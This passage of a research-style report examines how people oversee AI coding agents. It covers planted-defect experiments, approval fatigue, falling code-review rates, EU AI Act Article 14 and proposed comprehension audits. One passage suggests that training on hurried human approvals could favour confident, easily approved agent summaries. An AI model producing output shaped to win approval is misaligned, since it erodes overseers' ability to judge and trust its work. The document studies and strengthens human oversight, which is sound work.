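| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated capital and small letters as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
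| Add up charges and refunds | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

One participant explained that they assumed the solution was correct once the test cases and the checks had passed. The experiment had no condition without checks, so it can't show how many more defects people would have found without seeing a pass. However, participants relied on the required checks alone in only six of the 71 cases. Usually they did something more, but often it could not have exposed the defect.

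In 23 cases, participants ran a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a specific test. Of the 43 failures, 29 happened because the participant never tested a risk specific to the task.

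The refund task shows how specific a test has to be. Testing a cancelled charge checks a real requirement but misses the defect, because the faulty code handles cancellations correctly. A charge followed by an equal refund should total zero, but with the faulty code it doesn't. The hourly position fixes on the *Royal Majesty* had the same weakness as the general checks, since no number of them could have revealed the error. An agent's check of its own work is not independent either, because the misunderstanding that produced the defect may also affect its answer.

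Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 on all six tasks, although the share of defects resolved ranged from 8% to 75%. Developers' confidence was therefore almost no help in identifying which functions were faulty.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more useful. The 16 who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, nearly a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They typed for a smaller share of the time on those tasks, which may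 mean they were reading or thinking. Measures of eye movement, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

### Skill with code and skill with agents

Beginners resolved about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall relationship between programming level and success was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success, so people who often delegated work to agents had apparently not learned from this how to find an agent's mistakes. Less experienced programmers were no less confident than the others.

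Anthropic also found that more knowledgeable users did better in ordinary use. It used its own model to rate each user's expertise in the task from session transcripts. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for other users. Most of the improvement was between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough to redirect an agent when it visibly goes wrong.

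These figures are weaker evidence about faults that nobody sees. A session counted as a verified success if its transcript contained evidence such as passing tests or a saved change, which a session with a silent defect would also produce. The expertise ratings are also partly circular. Users were rated as more expert partly because they corrected the agent rather than the reverse, and a user who corrects the agent successfully is likely to have a successful session.

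Because the defects were planted, the study measures how often people find such mistakes, not how often today's agents make them. Participants had little at stake, and one said they would check more in a serious task. But participants also knew researchers were observing them, and they supervised the agent for only one session. Developers who have watched an agent succeed for months may check less.

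### After a failure and after feedback

Dissanayake and colleagues expected that a visible failure would make people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully. Overall, participants resolved about 40% of silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the same round. But the timing may have mattered. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two.

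Complacency appears to have returned very quickly, faster than it did after the manual periods in the 1990s experiments. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the two groups did not have the same mix of easy and hard tasks. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but it would have been much weaker if participants had resolved just one more of the 11 defects. In a standard test comparing 12 of 24 with 2 of 11, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

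A larger change came after participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They did extra checking about 92% of the time in both rounds. Recognition improved most, from 31% of cases to 54%. One participant had felt sure of all three solutions, learned that one had failed, and concluded that the later questions might contain traps.

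Feedback or practice may have caused this improvement. By the second round, everyone had spent three tasks learning how the interface worked and what kinds of requirements the functions had. Every participant received feedback, so there was no group to show how much people would have improved without it, unlike in the experiments with altered word lists. Average confidence hardly changed between the coding rounds, so if feedback helped, it did so without making people much less confident.

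The result is still encouraging for periodic reviews. Developers usually hear about the faults in their code weeks later, or never. In a review with planted defects, they would learn immediately which ones they had missed. It is unknown whether the benefit would last beyond the session.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

If knowing code helps people catch an agent's mistakes, it matters whether they still learn it while AI does part of the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could see their code and would write a complete solution on request. The others worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

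The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference was statistically significant and fairly large. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance.

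The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think the developers learned through this practice, which an assistant removes by preventing errors.

The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and described six habits.

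| Habit | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and resolved errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then left all the coding to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
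| Repeatedly had AI find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The first three groups averaged about 69%, weighted by size, close to the score of the developers without AI, and the last three averaged about 33%. Using AI to write code did not in itself prevent learning, since the highest-scoring pair used it that way. But people chose their own habits, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better prepared. Only an experiment that assigned the habits at random could show that they cause the difference. With two to seven people in each group, the order within each half of the table means little.

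Other experiments give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes Contractor and Reyes's supervised study of 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. Again, participants had chosen how to use it.

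Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant rather than an agent, and they suspect that agents would reduce learning further. Chat users have to work out what to ask, and some in the study spent several minutes composing a question. An agent needs fewer instructions and often leaves the user with no errors to resolve. The prediction is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test it. The experiment measured what people learned about something new within about an hour, so it doesn't show that experienced developers lose what they already know.

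### Two readings of fewer approvals

In a February 2026 study of its usage data, Anthropic reported that people approve fewer of Claude Code's actions one by one as they gain experience with it. According to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. This could mean that supervision is getting worse, or that people have found a better way to supervise.

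Mitchell and colleagues argue for the first reading. In their account, supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe and correct, and the agent's plans, commands and results arrive faster than anyone can read them. Most requests are harmless, so people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which developers call approval fatigue. They fall back on shortcuts, such as taking the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also no longer do the work that taught them to recognise mistakes.

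Software developers who supervise coding agents may also contribute to a feedback loop. The makers of AI systems use people's approvals as evidence of good performance when they evaluate agents and train language models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may, without anyone intending it, favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

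There is good evidence that developers use passing tests as a shortcut for judging an agent's work, and the silent defects show how this can fail. There is less evidence that supervising an agent causes lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of essay writing, general AI use and older forms of automation, along with developers' own reports. None of these tested people's unaided skill before and after they supervised coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. That difference makes supervision harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

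Anthropic's data also offer some support for the second reading. Learn Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an unofficial summary, reports that users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns when they were new and 9% when they were experienced. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. On this account, they have stopped paying attention to routine requests and focus on the moments that need it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more reserved, emphasising that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

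Part of the shift may have nothing to do with trust or skill. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's text, points out that manual approval is the default setting. Some users may have changed it to suit their preferences once they knew how. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to continue, so they may have differed from other new users from the start.

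### What interruption rates leave out

A developer who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent. Once the developer turns on automatic approval, interrupting becomes the main way to intervene. Developers could therefore interrupt more often while intervening less overall.

Longer turns also offer more occasions to interrupt. Suppose that a new user's prompt sets off five actions and an experienced user's sets off 12, which are the averages that Anthropic found for novices and experts in a task. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the number of interruptions per action is:

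0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 for the new user

0.09 ÷ 12 = 0.0075 for the experienced user

The experienced user interrupts more turns but allows more actions between interruptions. The real figures may differ, because expertise in a task is not the same as experience with the tool, but a rate per turn is not enough to answer the question.

The two rates also don't measure whether people interrupt at the right moments. If ten turns in 100 contain a serious fault, one developer could stop nine of the faulty turns, and another could stop nine sound ones after a change of mind. Both would have an interruption rate of 9%. People are also most likely to interrupt when they see something odd, so they are less likely to stop an agent over a defect with no visible signs. For example, they may interrupt an agent that is searching the wrong folder but accept code that ignores refunds.

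Approval rates are just as ambiguous. Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate, but careful users would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were reasonable. To tell whether users are reviewing requests carefully or approving them out of habit, researchers would have to know which requests users should have refused, for example by planting some, and then ask users to explain their decisions.

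### Proposals for keeping supervisors able to intervene

Mitchell and colleagues want agent developers, and organisations that use agents, to treat the supervisor's mental needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They recommend deciding in advance which actions an agent may take alone, and letting it finish a meaningful unit of work before a person reviews the whole change, rather than requiring approval for every action. They agree with Anthropic's experienced users that constant approval wastes attention, but disagree with them about whether those users still know enough when an important decision comes.

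Some proposals make people think before they approve. The software could ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's answer, or to state what assumption their approval rests on. Recording a view first suits the failures that Dissanayake and colleagues observed. A developer who had written down "a charge and an equal refund must come to zero" before seeing the code would have had the test they needed. A general question at the moment of approval seems less promising. The word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference to the students in Skitka's flight simulation, and people can learn to answer a familiar question without thinking.

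Organisations could also measure supervision by looking for people whose reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same, or by planting known errors and seeing who catches them. Developers who miss an error could be given a break, a different task or more training. The planted errors would need to vary, as the process-plant experiments showed, and someone would have to make sure that none reached customers. Developers who know that the company times reviews could leave the window open to make their reviews look longer, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a measure loses its value once people try to satisfy it. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

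One suggestion for preserving skill is that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. Two findings support trying this: there is a link between Python skill and success with silent defects, and developers in the Trio experiment seem to have benefited from resolving their own errors. The practice would take up some of the time that agents save. Nobody has established how many hours of unaided coding a developer would need, or whether writing code by hand maintains the ability to find faults in code they didn't write.

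The last group of proposals concerns the job itself. People who benefit when the agent's work goes through should not approve it, and employers should drop targets that reward the amount of output. These changes address the supervisor's motives, which Sterz and colleagues counted among the conditions for effective oversight. Mitchell and colleagues tested none of the proposals and mention early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

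### Human review in open-source projects

Outside the laboratory, the best available records come from open-source projects, whose code and discussions are public. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and others can review it and comment on particular lines before somebody merges it into the project. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counted these reviews in 2,135 projects of organisations that develop AI. It compared early 2024, before coding agents left any traces in the records, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

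In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level (about 1.4 comments) for changes with traces of AI use and 46% (about 1.8) for changes without them. Many tools leave no trace, so the second group probably includes a good deal of AI-written code too. The fall in both groups is therefore more informative than the difference between them.

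The share of changes that received any human review fell much less. It stayed near 80% for changes without traces of AI. For changes with traces, it was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more active contributors. The clearest decline was among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter, apparently with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30% by 2026. The researchers did not examine what the changes contained, and some may have been routine updates that needed little review.

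Reviewers therefore still open most changes but write less about each line. This need not mean that they are making less effort. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If comments per line fell to 46% of the earlier level, the number of comments on that contributor's code would have changed by a factor of about:

2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

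This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average over a different set of changes. It suggests that reviewers may be writing more comments in total than before, but fewer per line.

Reviewers may also have less to comment on, because AI-written code tends to be tidy and many review comments concern style. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would read line by line. A reviewer may also study a change closely and have no comments. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which developers must show that they understand AI-written work. They treat the falling rate as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of lost understanding. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

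In July 2026, He and colleagues reported a less worrying result: output rose while revert rates stayed flat. Developers revert a change when they undo it after it has been merged, usually because it has caused trouble. If thinner review were letting through many more obvious faults, the share of changes reverted would probably rise. But because output rose, a flat rate still means more reverted changes in total.

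Developers also revert only the faults they notice. The participants who missed a silent defect handed over a faulty function that had passed its checks, usually with high confidence. The fault would not have shown up in a count of reverts until a customer asked about a missing refund. To learn how many such faults remain, researchers would have to test a sample of merged changes thoroughly and ask the people who approved them to explain how the code works.

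## Requiring proof of understanding: the EU AI Act and comprehension audits

In a comprehension audit, people would have to explain AI-written work they have approved. Bodkin and colleagues proposed such audits in October 2026 for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make certain AI systems understandable to the people who oversee them, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether those people understand.

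### What Article 14 requires

The Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others affect people's rights in areas that the Act lists, including education, recruitment, asylum and criminal justice. Software development is not on the list, so the rules don't normally cover a developer who supervises a coding agent.

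Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

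The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias.

Reversing a decision, such as the rejection of a job applicant, takes more knowledge than pressing a stop button, and understanding the software is not enough. A recruiter may know that a program ranks people with career gaps too low but still be unable to judge whether a particular applicant is a good engineer.

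For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 usually requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If they worked together, the second person may repeat the first one's mistake.

### Providers, deployers and the new dates

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

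Even if the provider of a hiring program designs a good warning display, the employer, as deployer, decides whether the overseer has 20 seconds or 20 minutes for each application. Heavy workloads, poor training and badly designed screens all contribute to automation bias, but the Act mentions the bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to provide competence, training and support should also cover the bias.

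Neither set of duties applies yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not change Article 14, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the duty to assign competent overseers also kept its wording, so the articles are no clearer about how much understanding is enough.

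Some companies expect to have to show little. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person is able to carry it out.

### Why the duty is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning about automation bias in the manual is not enough to comply with Article 14. The Article requires oversight to be effective, and a provider who never checks whether the warning works cannot know that the oversight is effective. Awareness may help somewhat, but explaining the bias to Skitka's students prevented only some of their errors.

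Proving a breach would be difficult. One bad decision does not show that an overseer relied too much on the system, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on psychologists, who could examine what information overseers received and when they made each decision. Time stamps might show, for example, that an overseer approved an application every 12 seconds for an hour.

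People may also disagree about which decision was right. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, ten women and ten men apply for a job, and a program selects three women and four men for interview. The provider's standard of fairness is that the selection rate for women should be at least 80% of the rate for men. Here it is:

0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75

The result falls short of the standard, but one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably accept it. An investigator could not tell from the acceptance alone whether the overseer had thought about the result. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly points out that nobody has set a clear standard for when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough.

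Some systems may escape the rules altogether because a provider can decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk. One ground for doing so is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can undermine that review, so a system meant only to support a decision may in effect make it.

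EU data protection law is stricter than the AI Act in one respect. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice considered whether a lender's decision depended decisively on an automated score, even if a person could formally decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still have made an automated decision under data protection law.

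Other countries are writing the overseer's ability into law more directly. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) mentions a proposed right to human review in Malaysia, under which the reviewer would need both the competence and the authority to overrule the machine. It also suggests that Vietnam's ban on obstructing human control of AI might cover people who lose their judgement by relying too much on AI. That reading seems optimistic, because the ban most naturally applies to deliberate interference.

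Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the AI Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They think experiments on each oversight arrangement would provide the best evidence, but doubt that legislators would require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

### Whether to keep rules that people may be unable to follow

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people cannot provide the oversight that most of them require, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty or controversial algorithms. An official can answer any objection by pointing out that a person has the final say. When the system does harm, that person takes the blame instead of the agency that chose the system or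 the company that sold it.

Green would require an agency to justify using any algorithm for a decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The experiment with planted coding errors supports Green's first claim for faults that are hard to see. But overseers can still be useful when something goes visibly wrong. Gaube and colleagues regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against risks that remain after technical measures. They warn, however, that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. Repealing Article 14 would leave these systems on the market while removing the provider's duty to include a way to stop them.

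Green's objection is therefore a better reason to change how regulators use oversight than to abolish it. Regulators could still require companies to provide an overseer, but not treat that person as evidence that the system is safe until the company has tested how many planted errors the person finds. A company whose overseers found few would have to show that its system is safe in another way.

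### A minimum threshold of understanding

Regulators who wanted such a test would need to know what to test. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding of a task that a person must keep to oversee AI meaningfully. This minimum depends on the field and the person's role.

They divide this understanding into three capacities. Verification is the ability to find errors in the output, including those hidden by fluent language. Reconstruction is the ability to work out the reasoning behind a task under time pressure and without an AI summary. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when work should stop or go to somebody else because evidence is missing or the risk is too high. Being good at one does not make up for lacking another. A doctor who notices a contradiction in an AI-written summary but can't reason through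 the case will know that something is wrong but not how to treat the patient.

For each role, an organisation would write down what the person must continue to understand, how to check it without AI, and what failure would look like. Software developers might have to diagnose a planted bug, and doctors might review a chart containing deliberate errors. One sign of failure among developers is that they start handing bugs back to the AI instead of diagnosing them, a habit associated with low scores in the Trio experiment.

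Lin and colleagues say that the threshold does not require full manual skill, but the two are hard to separate. They would not require doctors to diagnose patients without AI, yet one check they suggest is having doctors list the possible diagnoses unaided. A doctor who can do that well has kept much of the skill of diagnosis.

The proposal includes no experiment or pass mark. Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often fails abruptly once understanding falls below a certain point, but a gradual decline could look just as sudden if nobody tested for it until an emergency. In the coding experiment, success with silent defects rose steadily with programming level, which seems more consistent with a gradual change than an abrupt one, though the groups were small. If the change is gradual, a pass mark can still be useful, but an organisation would have to choose it according to how much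 harm it is willing to risk.

If people fall below the threshold, the organisation should either give them time to practise or change how they use the AI. If no realistic amount of practice would be enough, Lin and colleagues suggest redesigning the system, changing the person's role (for example, by adding a second reviewer), or moving the responsibility to people who can exercise it. This answers part of Green's complaint, because an organisation could no longer blame an overseer for failing at a job that nobody in that position could do.

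### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues build on the threshold by proposing that a team that could not show adequate understanding would have to pause the affected work. Their proposal concerns companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where AI now writes most new code. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the output. People can supervise and approve output without understanding it. Both companies hold certificates for an international standard on managing AI, but the certification audits check whether management processes exist, not what the staff understand.

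An audit examines one "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. A contribution might be a completed experiment, a new set of training data or a change in how the company trains a model, and it may include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much the AI did.

The auditors would ideally come from outside the company and have access similar to an employee's. They would choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or shows signs of cursory review, such as a fall in human comments per line of code. They would study the code, results and records without telling the team, then schedule a meeting with enough notice for the team to attend but too little for it to learn what it should already know.

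The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. Auditors may use AI to prepare, but must ask questions and judge the answers from their own understanding.

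The contributors must deeply understand the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed, and they must know the findings and the analysis of results well. They can have a limited understanding of why the AI model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain that. No single person has to know everything, but at least one of them must be able to answer each important question.

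Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with two fictional audits that they wrote with the help of an AI model. In the first, a team has built a program that runs experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring version of a model to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to an experiment that ends early, the leader answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. The program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so an unfinished one could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened. The team fails the audit, although every change to the code had passed its tests and been reviewed.

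In the second, an engineer has repeated an evaluation after one result shifted by six points. The engineer can list three possible causes and explain why the team decided not to investigate further, but admits there was no good reason to discard the first result. The auditors pass the team with recommendations because they see this as poor scientific judgement rather than a lack of understanding. Another auditor might well disagree, since knowing when to discard a result is part of understanding an analysis.

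A team can pass, pass conditionally, or fail. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing less serious gaps. After a failure, the company must pause both work on the contribution and the release of anything that depends on it until auditors confirm that the team has corrected the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release products, and the company may have to withdraw earlier ones. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

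The contributors or their managers can appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team extra time to study. The work normally stays paused during the appeal. A failed comprehension audit would pause only the work, whereas the rules for reactor operators restrict the person who fails a test.

### How many audits a company would need

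Auditors could examine only a small part of a company's work. If a share *f* of its contributions would fail and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 25% would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance:

1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99

This assumes that auditors recognise every failure. Suppose that they recognise only 60%, because some teams talk convincingly about work they don't understand. The auditors will then fail only 15% of contributions (0.6 × 0.25), and for the same 99% chance they need 29 audits:

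1 − 0.85²⁹ ≈ 0.99

The number rises quickly as failures become less common. The table's second column gives Bodkin and colleagues' figures, and the third applies the invented 60% to them.

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 99% chance if auditors recognise all failures | If they recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 152 |
| 10% | 44 | 75 |
| 25% | 17 | 29 |

Finding one failure reveals little about how common failures are. If 17 random audits produced exactly one, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 29% (a 95% confidence interval). Auditors can also be wrong in the other direction. If they mistakenly failed 2% of the teams that did understand their work, 17 audits would produce at least one false failure 29% of the time, even at a company with no problem at all:

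1 − 0.98¹⁷ ≈ 0.29

It therefore makes sense for a first failure to pause only the affected work and lead to closer scrutiny, and for penalties on a whole unit to depend mainly on repeated or very serious failures.

Random audits would also miss most of the poorly understood work. If a company completed 1,000 contributions in a quarter and 250 of them would fail an audit, 17 audits would find about four of those. Audits are better at revealing a problem than at fixing it, so most of the benefit would have to come from how the company and its staff respond.

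Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to study their work more carefully if they know an audit is possible. They cite Mosier and colleagues' research on pilots, which only weakly supports that expectation because holding pilots accountable made no significant difference.

### Objections and replies

A team that hears about an upcoming audit might spend the night studying its own code. Auditors try to expose this by asking follow-up questions and looking for documents from the time of the approval. If the team has learned how the code works, it can better handle a future fault, but it still approved the work without understanding it. Auditors need the documents because a developer could sincerely but wrongly remember understanding a change, as pilots misremembered the signs of an engine fire. Honest contributors may also have forgotten details they knew at the time.

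People who fail an audit could be blamed for decisions made higher up, such as a deadline that left no time to read the code. Bodkin and colleagues would forbid employers from disciplining people or lowering their performance reviews because of an audit, and would make an executive responsible for correcting a failure. These rules should help, but colleagues whose release is held up will still know which team was responsible.

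The auditors may depend on the company for income or continued access to its models. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so an auditing firm that loses one client loses a large part of its market. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.

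The amount of work looks manageable. For a pilot of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours for the auditors and 150 for the company's staff, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting the time needed to set up access. A pause could hurt the company far more, because it might delay a product while a rival releases its own. A company under that pressure could lower the standard for passing or give auditors less time. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues think rules binding all the competitors would work best.

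The most fundamental objection is that AI might review the work better than people can. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), experts with doctorates correctly answer about 65% of questions on GPQA, a test of advanced science, while the leading 2026 model answers about 94%. The comparison is imperfect, but a reviewer who disagreed with the model on such a question would usually be wrong. Some developers already rely on AI review. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first wrote.

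Bodkin and colleagues accept AI as an aid to review, but not as a substitute for human understanding until someone has shown that it is safe. A second copy of a model is likely to share the first one's blind spots, so it is hardly a more independent check than the position fixes on the *Royal Majesty* were. This objection is weaker against a different model with a good record of finding planted faults, which might catch many defects that people miss.

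Even with a very good AI reviewer, people would still have to decide what the system is for, which faults matter and whether the reviewer still deserves trust. AI developers could not make those decisions well if they no longer understood what they were building, but they would need less knowledge than the deep tier of a comprehension audit requires. If AI review proves reliable, companies could reasonably argue for examining people on a system's purpose, limits and failure modes rather than on how each part of the code behaves.

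### What a pilot would have to show

Bodkin and colleagues report no real-world trial of comprehension audits and describe their grading rules as immature. They propose a three-month pilot with two outside auditors. A failed audit would lead to a review but not to a binding pause. If 10% of contributions would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, or about 74% if the auditors recognised only 60% of failures.

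One of the conditions for success is that the auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of their ratings. That is a low bar if nearly everyone passes. Two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree about 90% of the time without sharing any standard at all:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed gaps in their understanding. Researchers could test the audits by including some people who had not worked on a contribution and had only studied an AI-written summary of it. The share who passed would measure how easily a prepared speaker can mislead the auditors, and could replace the invented 60%.

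A good explanation may also not be enough in an emergency. Kluge and Frank found that people can still know a procedure after becoming less skilled at carrying it out. Auditors could add a practical task to the meeting, such as finding a planted fault in the team's own code and restoring the last sound version without AI.
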